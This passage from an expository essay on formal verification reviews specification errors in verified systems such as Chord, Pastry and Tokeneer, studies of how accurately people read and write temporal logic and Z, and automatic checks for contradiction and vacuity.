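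The argument fits their most striking result, which is that they found no mistakes in how the systems carried out their protocols, despite searching specifically for them in a process that took more than eight months. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to program. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems do far more and have far more users.

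When the paper came out, a member of a system safety mailing list quoted its sentences about the 16 bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, replied that the quotation might mislead without the finding about protocols, and added that finding. He was right to add it, because it concerns the only part that the proofs covered.

### Naur's text formatter

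Disputes about errors in proved programs are much older than machine-checked proofs. In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program that arranges text into lines, with an informal proof that it met its requirements. Goodenough and Gerhart defended testing in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), at a time when some computer scientists thought only proof could establish correctness. They argued, among other things, that many published programs with proofs contained significant errors. They found seven errors in Naur's program, from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a later paper on the same problem.

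Goodenough and Gerhart blamed part of the trouble on Naur's English statement of the problem. They wrote a replacement, which went through several revisions. Lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE503* give the replacement's main rules. A new line may start only between words or at the beginning of the output. A break between words in the input becomes a single break character in the output. Each line holds as many words as possible without exceeding a fixed limit of MAXPOS characters.

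Even these rules depend on a charitable reading. Suppose MAXPOS is 5 and the text is "aa b c d". Filling the lines from the top gives "aa b" and then "c d". But the second line could hold three words, "b c d", if the first held only "aa". No arrangement puts as many words as possible on both lines. Most readers will take the rule to mean that each line should be filled before the next one starts, and a formal version would have to include that requirement.

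Bertrand Meyer, who later designed the programming language Eiffel, listed "seven sins" that specification writers commit and found six of them in the short replacement text (Meyer, 1985). One is *silence*, which means failing to cover some feature of the problem. The replacement left the term "line" almost undefined. Another is *overspecification*, which means describing a possible solution instead of the problem. The replacement gave instructions about a special end-of-text character that only certain computers of the time used. It was also ambiguous about errors. The output had to match the input up to the point of the error, but that point could be either the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word.

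Some of Meyer's charges are debatable. He thought the text contradicted itself by treating the input as a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A commenter on the 2016 summary pointed out that this is consistent, because in the text the input *is* a sequence of characters and *can be viewed* as a sequence of words.

The faults lay partly in Naur's code and partly in an English statement of what it should do. There was no formal specification until Meyer wrote one. The case still shows that careful experts make such mistakes. Goodenough and Gerhart criticized Naur, himself a careful author, and wrote an even more careful text, but Meyer found many faults in it. A reader, H. C. Lauer, also found minor misprints in one of Goodenough and Gerhart's programs, and they published a correction the same year. Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying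 Software Errors*, later used errors from influential published papers as material for a general classification.

### Chord and Pastry

Chord is a protocol that lets many computers share stored data without a central directory. Each member has a number, and the members form a ring in numerical order, with the highest followed by the lowest. Every member keeps a pointer to the next one, its *successor*, and at least one spare pointer to a member further on, in case the successor fails. Computers join and fail all the time, so the members regularly run routines that repair their pointers. The protocol is correct if these routines always restore a single ordered ring once the joining and failing stop. Otherwise, some members can become permanently unreachable.

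The 2001 paper that introduced the Chord protocol advertised its "provable correctness", and a later paper listed properties that were supposed to be invariants. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave wrote the protocol and seven such properties in Alloy, a modelling language whose tool searches every case up to a small size. She kept the original assumptions about failures and found that none of the seven was an invariant of the 2001 version. A later published version satisfied one of them but was still incorrect.

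Her simplest counterexample for the property that the network never splits starts with two members, 25 and 60:

1. Each is the other's successor, so each one's spare pointer leads back to itself.
2. Computers 31 and 19 join. The ring is now 25, 31, 60, 19 and back to 25. Members 25 and 60 have new successors but have not yet updated their spare pointers.
3. Computers 31 and 19 both fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 find their successors dead and use their spare pointers instead. Each now points to itself.

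The network is now two rings with one member each, and repair cannot reunite them. The original papers assumed that a failure never leaves a member without a live computer to point to. This sequence satisfies that assumption because each member can still point to itself.

No machine had checked the original proof. Zave (2010), in *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, described it as an informal argument that used ill-defined terms and covered computers joining the network but not failing. With Alloy's help, she proved that the protocol is correct if nothing ever fails. The main fault was therefore in the design, and the proof had missed it by leaving out failures, the harder case. Some of the invariants were also badly stated. One was too strong because it required a path of pointers between any two members. A computer that has just joined points into the ring before anything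 points to it, so a healthy network would violate this invariant.

Repairing Chord also revealed an unstated assumption. Zave (2015) showed that the ring needs at least one more member than each member's list has pointers, and her proof assumes that a group of members of this minimum size never leaves. If each list has two pointers, the ring needs at least three members, but the example above began with two. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) presented the first specification of operations that make Chord correct.

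It isn't clear how much these errors mattered to people running Chord. David Wetherall, who wrote the public review printed with the 2012 paper, noted that working systems must survive worse failures than the model allows, and may have other ways to repair a broken ring, such as restarting the stranded computers. Zave checked the websites of ten implementations, and none gave the version of the protocol it followed.

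A formal proof can also go wrong because its assumptions are false, as happened with Pastry, a protocol for the same kind of network. Lu's earlier proof in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems, took a number of statements for granted. *A Rigorous Correctness Proof for Pastry* gives counterexamples to several of these statements and to a main invariant that Lu could "prove" only by using false assumptions. The new proof needed a different design, but the essentials of the protocol stayed the same. Lu's conclusion was therefore roughly true, unlike the one about Chord, although the argument for it was unsound.

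### Tokeneer

The Tokeneer ID Station unlocks the door of a secure room when a visitor presents a valid smartcard and fingerprint. The US National Security Agency commissioned it to find out whether rigorous development was affordable. Praxis, a British company, wrote a 100-page specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and just under 10,000 lines of security-related code in SPARK, a language with its own proof tools. The project took 260 person-days. Its documents and code became public in 2008, so anyone could check them for mistakes.

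By about 2010 people had reported five defects, which had survived for different reasons. One was that the program multiplied a number from a configuration file by ten before checking that it was small enough, so a bad file could stop the program, possibly with the door open. Praxis had left this kind of overflow out of its proofs because the tools of the time handled it poorly. Another defect, an "and" that should have been an "or", could clear a warning flag. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis found it within an hour of starting to read the code.

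A third defect resulted from a specification that was too weak. A routine that looks up a cryptographic key tested the wrong value, almost certainly because a programmer had copied a line and not changed it. Nobody had written a postcondition for that routine, and the tools treat a missing postcondition as "true", as in Ladkin's example, so the proof succeeded despite the error. The remaining two defects were harmless, though one was in code that the developers had hidden from the analyser.

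Woodcock and colleagues then asked whether anyone could get into the room by accident. They built a second model of the station from its requirements and used it to generate tests that each violated one precondition. After testing 12 operations, they had found nine surprising behaviours.

In one scenario, an authorised visitor enters and the door closes behind her but stays unlocked for a set period. A new colleague then tries his own card. The station rejects it, but he doesn't notice the message, opens the door and walks in. None of the station's six formal security properties requires the person who enters to be the person whom the station authorised. An environment assumption was meant to cover this gap, because staff had undertaken not to follow one another in, but the colleague breaks it unintentionally.

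In another, a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty floppy disk. The station cannot read the disk, so it switches to its default settings, which include a later closing time. The officer sees an error message but checks only the setting he meant to change, which by coincidence has the same value in the defaults. That evening, the later closing time lets someone enter after hours. Woodcock and colleagues count this as a breach of the sixth security property, by which the settings change only if an administrator is logged on. But the officer was a logged-on administrator, so the station satisfied the property as written. People presumably wanted an administrator to *choose* the settings, which the property does not require. The developers had no proof of this property in any case.

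Woodcock and colleagues still thought Tokeneer was secure, because all the scenarios they described were unlikely. They also noted that the developers' testers had found the floppy-disk problem and closed the case as solved.

*Bursting the formal methods bubble* (Jones, 2017) suggests that so few defects had come to light because very few people had used the software in earnest, and points to work that found 20 more problems, half of which could lead to failure. *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (AdaCore, 2018) gives a more favourable account. It describes how AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, verified the program again with a newer version. After translation, 234 checks remained unproved. AdaCore reduced these to 39, which engineers justified by argument. Most of the 39 remained unproved because the tool lacked the information that certain pieces of text are always short. AdaCore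 also planted four security flaws in the code, and the tool found them all. It could not have found the scenario of the colleague at the unlocked door, because that scenario violates none of the written properties.

### The problem of selected cases

We know about these cases because people went looking for faults and found some. Estimating an error rate would require a count of the verified systems that were examined equally hard, including those that turned out to be fine, and these cases don't provide one. The three distributed systems were prototypes, Zave chose Chord because its proofs looked doubtful to her, and Tokeneer attracted attention because its developers had published everything.

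The numerators are also uncertain. IronFleet's developers would count one specification bug instead of two. The count for Tokeneer is five, or 14 with the surprising behaviours, or more with the problems Jones cites, depending on who searched and what they counted as a defect. Fonseca and colleagues' figures don't establish that specification errors are an eighth of the faults in verified systems, because the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications and acknowledge that bugs elsewhere may be under-represented.

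Researchers have little reason to publish an inspection that found no errors, so published results make verified systems look worse than they are. But many errors that make a specification too weak probably remain unnoticed. IronSpec, a tool that researchers later built to test specifications, found ten errors.

Comparing verified and unverified products is more informative when the same people test both with the same method, as Yang and colleagues did for compilers in 2011. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang's team tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that its output behaves as the source program does. The other ten therefore averaged at least 31 bugs each. The ratio is only a rough guide because compilers differ in size and features. In their summary, Fonseca and colleagues also do not say which of CompCert's 11 bugs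 came from its specification and which from unverified code. Yang and colleagues concluded that verification reduces bugs in compilers but does not replace testing.

This agrees with Fonseca and colleagues' search for protocol bugs, which found none and is the best evidence in this group that verified parts are reliable. It is stronger evidence than most searches that find nothing, because they spent months on it and their methods did find bugs in the code around the verified parts.

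Specification errors are harder to count than compiler bugs because counting them requires knowing the intended meaning, which people in these cases often worked out only after something looked wrong. Measuring an error rate would require a different kind of study, in which researchers fix the intended meaning first and then test how often people write or read the formula correctly.

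## How accurately people read and write formal specifications

A study can fix a specification's intended meaning in advance by using a game, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win.

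They chose between three answers: "valid", "invalid, because blue can lose", and "invalid, because no plan can meet it". Suppose a specification requires blue to keep clear of red at all times and to reach the flag at some point, but the author forgot to require blue to come home. The second answer would be correct, because a plan that stops at the flag meets the specification without winning. The third would be correct if the specification required blue to reach the flag in two steps when it is ten steps away.

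### Worse than approving everything

Siu and his colleagues tested 62 adult volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60, half of which were valid. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

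On average, participants scored higher than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random, but slightly lower than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time. Individual scores differed widely, with a standard deviation larger than the nine points or so that random guessing alone would produce.

Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The length and nesting of the specification made no significant difference either, though the study covered only a narrow range of each. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be perfect). General education had a significant effect in one analysis but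 not in a simpler one.

Participants were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. If this holds for reviewers in general, asking them how sure they are won't reveal which approvals to double-check.

Participants also evidently called specifications valid too readily. Most of their answers were right when a specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Part of the second result comes from the scoring, because a guesser would be wrong two times in three, and someone who saw that a specification was bad but gave the wrong reason was also marked wrong. But a guesser would do just as badly on valid specifications, and participants did much better than that.

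This *bias towards approval* may come from how people search. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one. That shows only that blue *can* win under the specification. A single losing plan is enough to reject the specification, so calling it valid requires ruling out every losing plan, which takes more effort.

These results matter partly because researchers often recommend temporal logic as a way to make the behaviour of robots and AI systems understandable to people. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none included a test on anyone other than the authors.

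### Requiring participants to draw their plans

If people approve too readily because they stop at the first winning plan, it might help to make them look for more. In a follow-up that is also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, under one of three conditions:

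- The control group only gave answers.
- The second group had to draw plans first. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three plans that met the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that met it and lost.
- The third group did the same, but a program checked whether each plan really met the specification, and rejected it if not.

Hurley and her colleagues call the last two conditions *active learning*, an education term for exercises that make students do something with the material. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

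That doesn't show that drawing plans is useless. With about 18 people in each group who varied this much, a real improvement of ten points would have had at best an even chance of producing a significant result. The scoring also put the third group at a disadvantage, because its members could give up and guess after three failed attempts in a row, and Hurley and colleagues marked all of these guesses wrong, even the correct ones. Still, a large improvement would probably have been visible, and there was none.

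The rise from 45% to 65% is not evidence of progress, because Hurley's participants had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would have earned them 50% rather than 33%. The first group scored 12 points above guessing and the second 15. Even these margins are hard to compare, since the second study used a different game, longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols) and different training, and gave participants only one way to call a specification invalid. In both studies, most participants could not reliably validate a specification for a very simple game.

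### Reading and writing temporal logic

The STL experiments tested people's reasoning all the way from a formula to its consequences in a game, while researchers at Brown University and elsewhere have tested smaller steps in linear temporal logic (LTL). Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though many in the audience knew some LTL.

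The researchers first had 90 students write questions for one another. Three later surveys reused the questions that had produced the most interesting mistakes. For each question, participants translated a formula into English, translated an English sentence into a formula, or decided whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

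Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, then ran five more surveys. Three of these also covered a version of LTL for runs that end, which is useful for describing a program that terminates. The percentages of wrong translations were:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 US logic students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
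| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| 11 US logic students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |
| 22 UK students, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| 18 UK students, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a specialist symposium, 2023 | 20 | 34 |
| 31 US beginners, before a lecture, 2022 | 48 | 66 |
| 24 of the same class, after a lecture | 39 | 63 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the questions varied. In the UK and symposium surveys, people also translated most items twice, once for each version of LTL, so one misunderstanding could count as two errors. But every group, including the researchers, had a higher error rate when writing formulas than when reading them. The easiest task in the later surveys was matching a formula to a sequence of states, with error rates of 2% to 3% among the UK students and 8% in the symposium group.

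The difference in accuracy between reading and writing may be smaller than it looks, because a reader can translate a formula correctly without understanding it. Someone who translates "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" has only copied the words. A misunderstanding is harder to hide when writing, because a formula has one exact meaning that researchers can compare with the right answer.

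Writers also have to put in things that the English sentence leaves out. The most common mistake in the 2022 study was a missing "always". One sentence required the red light, whenever it is on, to go off in the next state and come back on in the one after. A typical wrong answer was:

`Red => (next(not Red) and next(next(Red)))`

Without an "always" around it, an LTL formula applies only to the first state. If the red light is off at the start, this formula is true whatever happens later. The specification is far too weak, so a model checker would accept almost any system whose light starts off.

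Another sentence asked for the red light to be on in exactly one state. Twelve of the students in the 2021 survey, and several researchers, made the same kind of mistake, of which this is an example:

`eventually(Red and next(always(not Red)))`

This requires a state in which the light is on and after which it stays off. It doesn't forbid the light from coming on earlier, so a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good satisfies the formula, even though it was on twice. A correct version is:

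`(not Red) until (Red and next(always(not Red)))`

People who made this mistake seem to read "eventually" as "the first time that". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and, in their later surveys, in 24 answers from 14 people.

Ambiguous wording in the questions caused some of the errors. When a sentence stated that the blue light "will turn on", some students required it to be off first, a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended. The researchers reworded the sentences, and such answers almost disappeared. Yet the next group of students still got 47% of their formulas wrong, so ambiguous questions can't explain most of the errors.

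### What "until" requires

The word "until" causes trouble even for people who know its definition. The formula "x until y" is true if y holds in some state, and x holds in every state before that one. Here are four runs of a panel with a red and a green light, where the lights in the last column stay as they are forever:

| Run | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 onwards | "Red until Green" |
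|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | red | red, green | red | true |
| B | red | red | red | red | false |
| C | green | none | none | none | true |
| D | red | none | green | green | false |

Run A satisfies the definition because red is on in states 1 and 2 and green comes on in state 3. The definition puts no condition on red from state 3 onward, so red may stay on forever. Some participants believed that red had to go off when green came on, so they would call run A a violation. That assumption is natural in everyday English, where "she worked in Paris until 2020" implies that she then stopped.

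Run B does not satisfy "Red until Green" because green never comes on. About half of the 57 logic students, and nine of the 11 in the later group, thought the formula allowed red to stay on forever without green. Two of the 29 researchers made the same mistake. Run C satisfies the formula because green is on from the start, so there are no earlier states in which red must be on.

Either mistake could lead a reviewer to approve a bad specification. For example, a specification might say "the signal is red until the train has left the section". A reviewer who thinks "until" makes the signal change afterwards will not notice that the specification doesn't require it to change. An author who thinks "until" allows the train to stay in the section forever may write a specification that is too strong, because it requires every train to leave eventually, even one that breaks down.

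Experts can also slip on this definition. Greenman and colleagues list `always(Red) until (not Red)` as a common wrong answer and describe it as unsatisfiable. But the formula is true if the light is off in the first state, for the same reason as in run C. Otherwise it is false, because red can't be on forever and also go off.

Misunderstanding of "until" may also explain some of the evidence for a bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants had more trouble recognising sequences that violated a formula than sequences that satisfied it, which they took as a sign of the same bias. But someone who thinks that red may stay on forever will always err by accepting a sequence that the formula forbids, and this was by far the most common mistake on these questions.

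### What speakers leave unsaid

Greenman and colleagues classified the mistakes by what was wrong with the formula. Colin Gordon, a computer scientist at Drexel University, looked for a cause in the English sentences. Speakers can communicate more than their words strictly mean. For example, "She paid and left" suggests that she paid first, but "and" doesn't mean "and then", because a speaker can add "though not in that order" without contradiction. Linguists call a part of a message that can be canceled this way an *implicature*.

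A reader has to decide which of these implied meanings belong in the formula. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon (2025) examined whether each wrong formula from the 29 researchers and the last 11 students could result from making that decision wrongly. He linked 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25 to a wrong decision of this kind.

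One researcher, for instance, wrote this for the sentence about a light that is on in exactly one state:

`(not Red) until (Red and always(not Red))`

In LTL, "always" includes the current state, so this formula requires the red light to be on and off at the same moment. The formula would be correct if "and" meant "and then", as it can in English, and the researcher may have carried that meaning over into the logic.

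Most of the mistakes that Gordon explains are missing "always" operators, which he connects with sentences that can describe either a single event or a habit. "The alarm sounds when the door opens" could describe one occasion or every time the door opens, and in English often only the context shows which is meant. An author who reads the sentence as a single event will leave out "always".

I find this plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Gordon did all the classifying himself, and he could see the correct answer while he looked for an explanation. In most cases he relabelled a category that Greenman and colleagues had already found, and a student who forgot that a formula applies to the first state would write the same thing. He acknowledges that he can't rule out random slips from the data, and that nobody recorded whether participants were native speakers of English. A better test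 would give some people the original sentences and others a version that cancels the implied meaning, such as "every time this happens, not just the first". If Gordon is right, the second group should make fewer mistakes.

Designers can sometimes change a specification language when one of its words misleads people. Electrum, an extension of the Alloy modelling language, used "after" for the operator that refers to the next state. In English, "after" goes between two things, and some students wrote formulas like "Red after (not Red)". Electrum silently inserted "and" wherever it found a space between two terms, so it accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues reported this to Alloy's board, which agreed that the language should no longer insert "and" between terms on the same line. The mistake now produces an error message.

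### Specifications in near-English

A restricted form of English might avoid both the difficulty of symbols and the ambiguity of ordinary English. Some engineers write requirements by filling in the blanks of fixed sentences, called *specification patterns*, each of which has an exact formal meaning. One example is "It is always the case that if R holds ...".

Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, tested 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, on the pattern language HanforPL. They showed each person 17 patterns, each with four timing diagrams, and asked whether the behaviour in each diagram met the requirement. A program determined the right answers, and guessing would have given a score of 50%. The 26 people who had never used HanforPL got 75% right and the ten who had used it got 79%,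 a difference that was not statistically significant.

These averages understate how well people understand the language in ordinary use, because Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases. For the simplest pattern, "R holds", 99% of answers were right. The errors were concentrated in a few phrases that most people would consider clear:

- "Once R becomes satisfied" applies only when R changes from false to true. If R was true from the beginning of the diagram, there was no change, but only 11% to 17% of answers were right. Participants apparently imagined that R had been false just before the diagram started.
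- "If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" allows S to hold at the same time as R. About half of the participants rejected this, perhaps because they thought of R as the cause of S and expected a delay.
- "If R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to hold without R. More than a third of participants called this a violation, including five of the six with little or no training in logic.

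The language's designers had also made a mistake by using "holds after at most 2 seconds" inconsistently. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R has to stay true once the time is up, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to be true for a moment. Henkel and colleagues found the inconsistency while preparing the survey and left it in to see what effect it would have. About 90% of answers matched the official meaning of the second sentence, compared with 53% for the first.

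Experience with formal logic predicted the number of right answers well (a correlation of 0.65), but experience in requirements engineering was not a significant predictor. This is a problem for a language meant to let people without training in logic read specifications. Near-English is easy to read, but readers assume everyday meanings and may not suspect that the formal meaning is different. This could also explain why the English text in the capture-the-flag study was popular but didn't make people more accurate.

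### Earlier experiments with Z

People make systematic mistakes when they reason about "if", "and" and "not" in ordinary language. In *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) investigated whether people make the same mistakes in Z, the formal notation in which Praxis later wrote the Tokeneer specification.

As Siu and colleagues summarise the results, computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about it. They used the shortcuts that people use in everyday language. One is *matching bias*, which means treating a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. For example, to find a violation of the rule "if the valve is shut, the lamp is lit", one should check shut valves and unlit lamps. Someone with matching bias will check shut valves and *lit* lamps because the rule mentions both, although a lit lamp can never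 break the rule.

Participants reasoned less formally when the specification was about familiar objects. They also tended to approve specifications, as the capture-the-flag players did later. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the Z notation but not interpret it correctly.

A later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues also describe, had more favourable results. Students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations whose description was incomplete. But they were in the middle of a course on specification, and they were less accurate at working out consequences than at recognising symbols.

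In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter and his colleagues explain that such errors can persist because developers make most of the key decisions early in a project, when they write the specification, but get no feedback on them until the project is nearly complete. A programmer who misunderstands a command, by contrast, usually finds out within minutes.

### Objections to the experiments

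All these tasks, such as judging formulas about coloured lights, are artificial. An engineer who has worked on a railway for years would notice things that a laboratory volunteer would not. But real specifications are much longer, and the Z experiments suggest that familiarity with the subject can make people reason less carefully about the formula. So it isn't clear whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how often people make mistakes in practice.

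Lack of time explains some of the errors, but not all. Greenman and colleagues gave the researchers at the symposium only 15 minutes, although most finished later. The 57 logic students did the survey as homework, spent a median of 93 minutes on 19 questions, and still got almost half of their formulas wrong. But they received full credit for any honest attempt, so they may not have tried as hard as someone whose product depends on the answer.

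A more serious objection is that most participants had no tools. A working engineer can run a model checker and see a counterexample, which might expose a missing "always" immediately. Greenman and colleagues accept this, but point out that a tool won't help if the system and the formula contain the same mistake. Hurley's third group had an automatic checker and did no better, though the checker tested only the plans participants thought of themselves. The most useful figure would be how many errors people make with their usual tools, but none of these studies measured it.

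There were also few working specialists among the participants. Only 13 people in the first STL study said they were familiar with formal methods, and even they may have had little practice in looking for faults. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors and quality inspectors, whose job is to find broken rules, might be better at it than people who write specifications. The researchers who took part in the LTL studies are closer to specialists. Their error rates of 28% and 34% in writing formulas are the strongest evidence that expertise alone doesn't prevent mistakes.

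Accuracy can be a misleading measure because it depends on how many of the specifications are wrong. Half were wrong in the first STL study. If only 5% of a company's specifications are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them will be 95% accurate but find no errors. For a company that relies on review, the share of wrong specifications that reviewers catch matters more than accuracy, and the bias towards approval lowers that share.

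### Teaching and later work

Error rates vary widely between groups of students. After one lecture, the UK students of 2023 took the same LTL test as the American logic students and answered 92% of all questions correctly. Even if all their mistakes had been in the five writing questions, they would have got about 30% of those wrong, compared with 47% for the Americans. The UK students had chosen a specialised course late in their degree, which may explain the difference. In the American beginners' class, one lecture seems to have helped only a little, though the second test was harder than the first.

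Greenman and colleagues doubt that better explanations will be enough, since studies in other subjects have found that people keep their misconceptions when a teacher only tells them the right answer. They have used their catalogue of mistakes to build the LTL Tutor, an online course of exercises, but their 2024 paper gives no figures on whether it works. No independent group seems to have repeated the two STL experiments, which both came from Siu's laboratory at MIT.

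Some researchers are trying to spare people from writing formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) assumes that formalising requirements in temporal logic is error-prone, especially for non-experts. It uses active learning, in which a program learns by choosing which questions to ask. The program shows users possible runs of the system, they label each one as acceptable or not, and it discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. Users can also answer its questions in ordinary language if they are able to. They need a clear idea of what they want but no knowledge of logic. However, a wrong label could eliminate the correct formula.

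## Automatic checks for contradiction, vacuity and weakness

Some specification errors show up in the formal text, or in how it fits the program, so a tool can check for them without a separate statement of intent. This is useful because human readers tend to approve specifications too readily.

### Contradictions

If no behaviour can meet a specification, the specification is wrong whatever its author had in mind. The simplest case is a precondition that no input can meet, like the earlier one that n be greater than 10 and less than 5. A programmer can test for this by temporarily asking Dafny to prove something false:

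```
method Pick(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires 10 < n && n < 5
{
  assert false;
  r := 0;
}
```

The "assert" line makes Dafny try to prove "false" from everything it may assume at that point. Normally it can't, but here it succeeds because anything follows from a contradiction, and the programmer learns that the precondition can never hold. A failed proof is less conclusive, since the solver may have missed a contradiction.

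Verified code must prove a routine's precondition before calling it, so Dafny will normally reject the first verified call to `Pick`, which helps expose this mistake. The mistake can go unnoticed if only unverified code calls `Pick`.

For a postcondition, it matters exactly what one asks. Take Smith's factoring specification again, with positive whole numbers and both factors different from 1. If we ask a solver for any C, A and B that satisfy it, the solver might return 14, 2 and 7, and the specification would look fine. We should ask whether *every* permitted C has suitable factors, and then 7 is a counterexample. Writing P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, the two questions are:

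- ∃x ∃y (P(x) ∧ Q(x, y)): is there an input with an acceptable output?
- ∀x (P(x) ⇒ ∃y Q(x, y)): does every permitted input have an acceptable output?

The second is usually harder for a solver, because a counterexample is an input for which every possible output is wrong. Solvers sometimes stop without an answer to such questions.

Temporal properties have a similar problem. Suppose an engineer writes two rules for the printer's controller:

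`always(request => next(grant))`

`always(grant => next(not grant))`

Suppose one rule requires a grant in the step after every request, and a second forbids two grants in a row. The rules are consistent, because a run in which nothing ever happens satisfies both. But if requests arrive in steps 1 and 2, the first rule requires grants in steps 2 and 3, which the second forbids. So engineers also check whether a specification is *realisable*, meaning that some controller could meet it whatever its environment does. These rules are not realisable unless the environment never makes two requests in a row. A tool can find the conflict, but the engineer has to decide whether to allow slower grants, drop the second rule or add an assumption about the environment.

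### Detecting vacuity

A run in which nothing happens satisfies many properties, which is how the printer model without requests could pass its check. Engineers used to guard against this by writing extra properties by hand, for example to check that a request can occur. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an algorithm that generates such a check from the property itself. For the property `always(request => eventually(grant))`, it works like this:

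1. The model checker tests the property as written. If the property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample and there is no vacuous pass to look for.
2. If it holds, the tool replaces `eventually(grant)` with `false`. The result, `always(request => false)`, can hold only if no request ever occurs.
3. The model checker tests this new formula. If it holds too, the original property passed vacuously.
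4. If it fails, the model checker prints a run that contains a request. Since the original property holds in the model, that run also shows a request receiving its grant, and the engineer can check that it looks sensible.

One replacement is enough because `false` is the hardest condition to satisfy. If the property holds with `false` on the right of the arrow, it would hold with any other condition there.

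The same idea works on the left of the arrow, where the replacement that makes the property hardest to satisfy is `true`. This gives `always(true => eventually(grant))`, which requires grants to keep coming whether or not anyone asks. A controller that offers the printer to each computer in turn would satisfy it. The engineer may be happy with that design, but now knows that the original property never tested whether the controller responds to requests.

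Beer and his colleagues reported that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the surroundings. Both findings come from one team's experience rather than a controlled count, and they concern first runs, when a model is likely to be incomplete. Still, they suggest that an engineer shouldn't trust a first pass without checking it for vacuity.

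Their algorithm handled a restricted class of formulas and replaced only one part of each. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much richer logic and to every part of a formula. This raised the question of whether the extra checks were worth the time and would teach engineers anything. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) showed how to check a property and all its variants in a single pass, which takes little more time than the ordinary check and occasionally less.

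One of Purandare and Somenzi's cases was a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers. One property required that whenever a multiplication starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid, where "valid" excludes a format for very small numbers that the circuit doesn't support. The IBM method found nothing wrong, because multiplications do start in the model. Purandare and Somenzi instead replaced each of the smallest parts of the formula in turn, and 20 of the 24 variants still held. From these variants, they discovered that the model of the environment never set one of the circuit's inputs, and that an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was always valid, so the property didn't need its condition.

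Another warning was a false alarm. In a standard puzzle, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and two neighbours must never hold the same chopstick. The property described each philosopher's state as "thinking", "left", "right" or "both", depending on the chopsticks held. A philosopher holds the right chopstick if the state is "right" or "both". If the model stores each state as two bits, one per chopstick, "right" means that the right bit is on and the left bit is off. The tool can delete "the left bit is off" without changing the result, because "both" already covers the case where the left bit is on. It therefore reports a vacuous pass, although the property is correct.

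So although IBM found that a vacuous pass always indicated a real problem, the same is not true of the more thorough check. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, likewise note that users find many vacuity reports highly informative but others meaningless.

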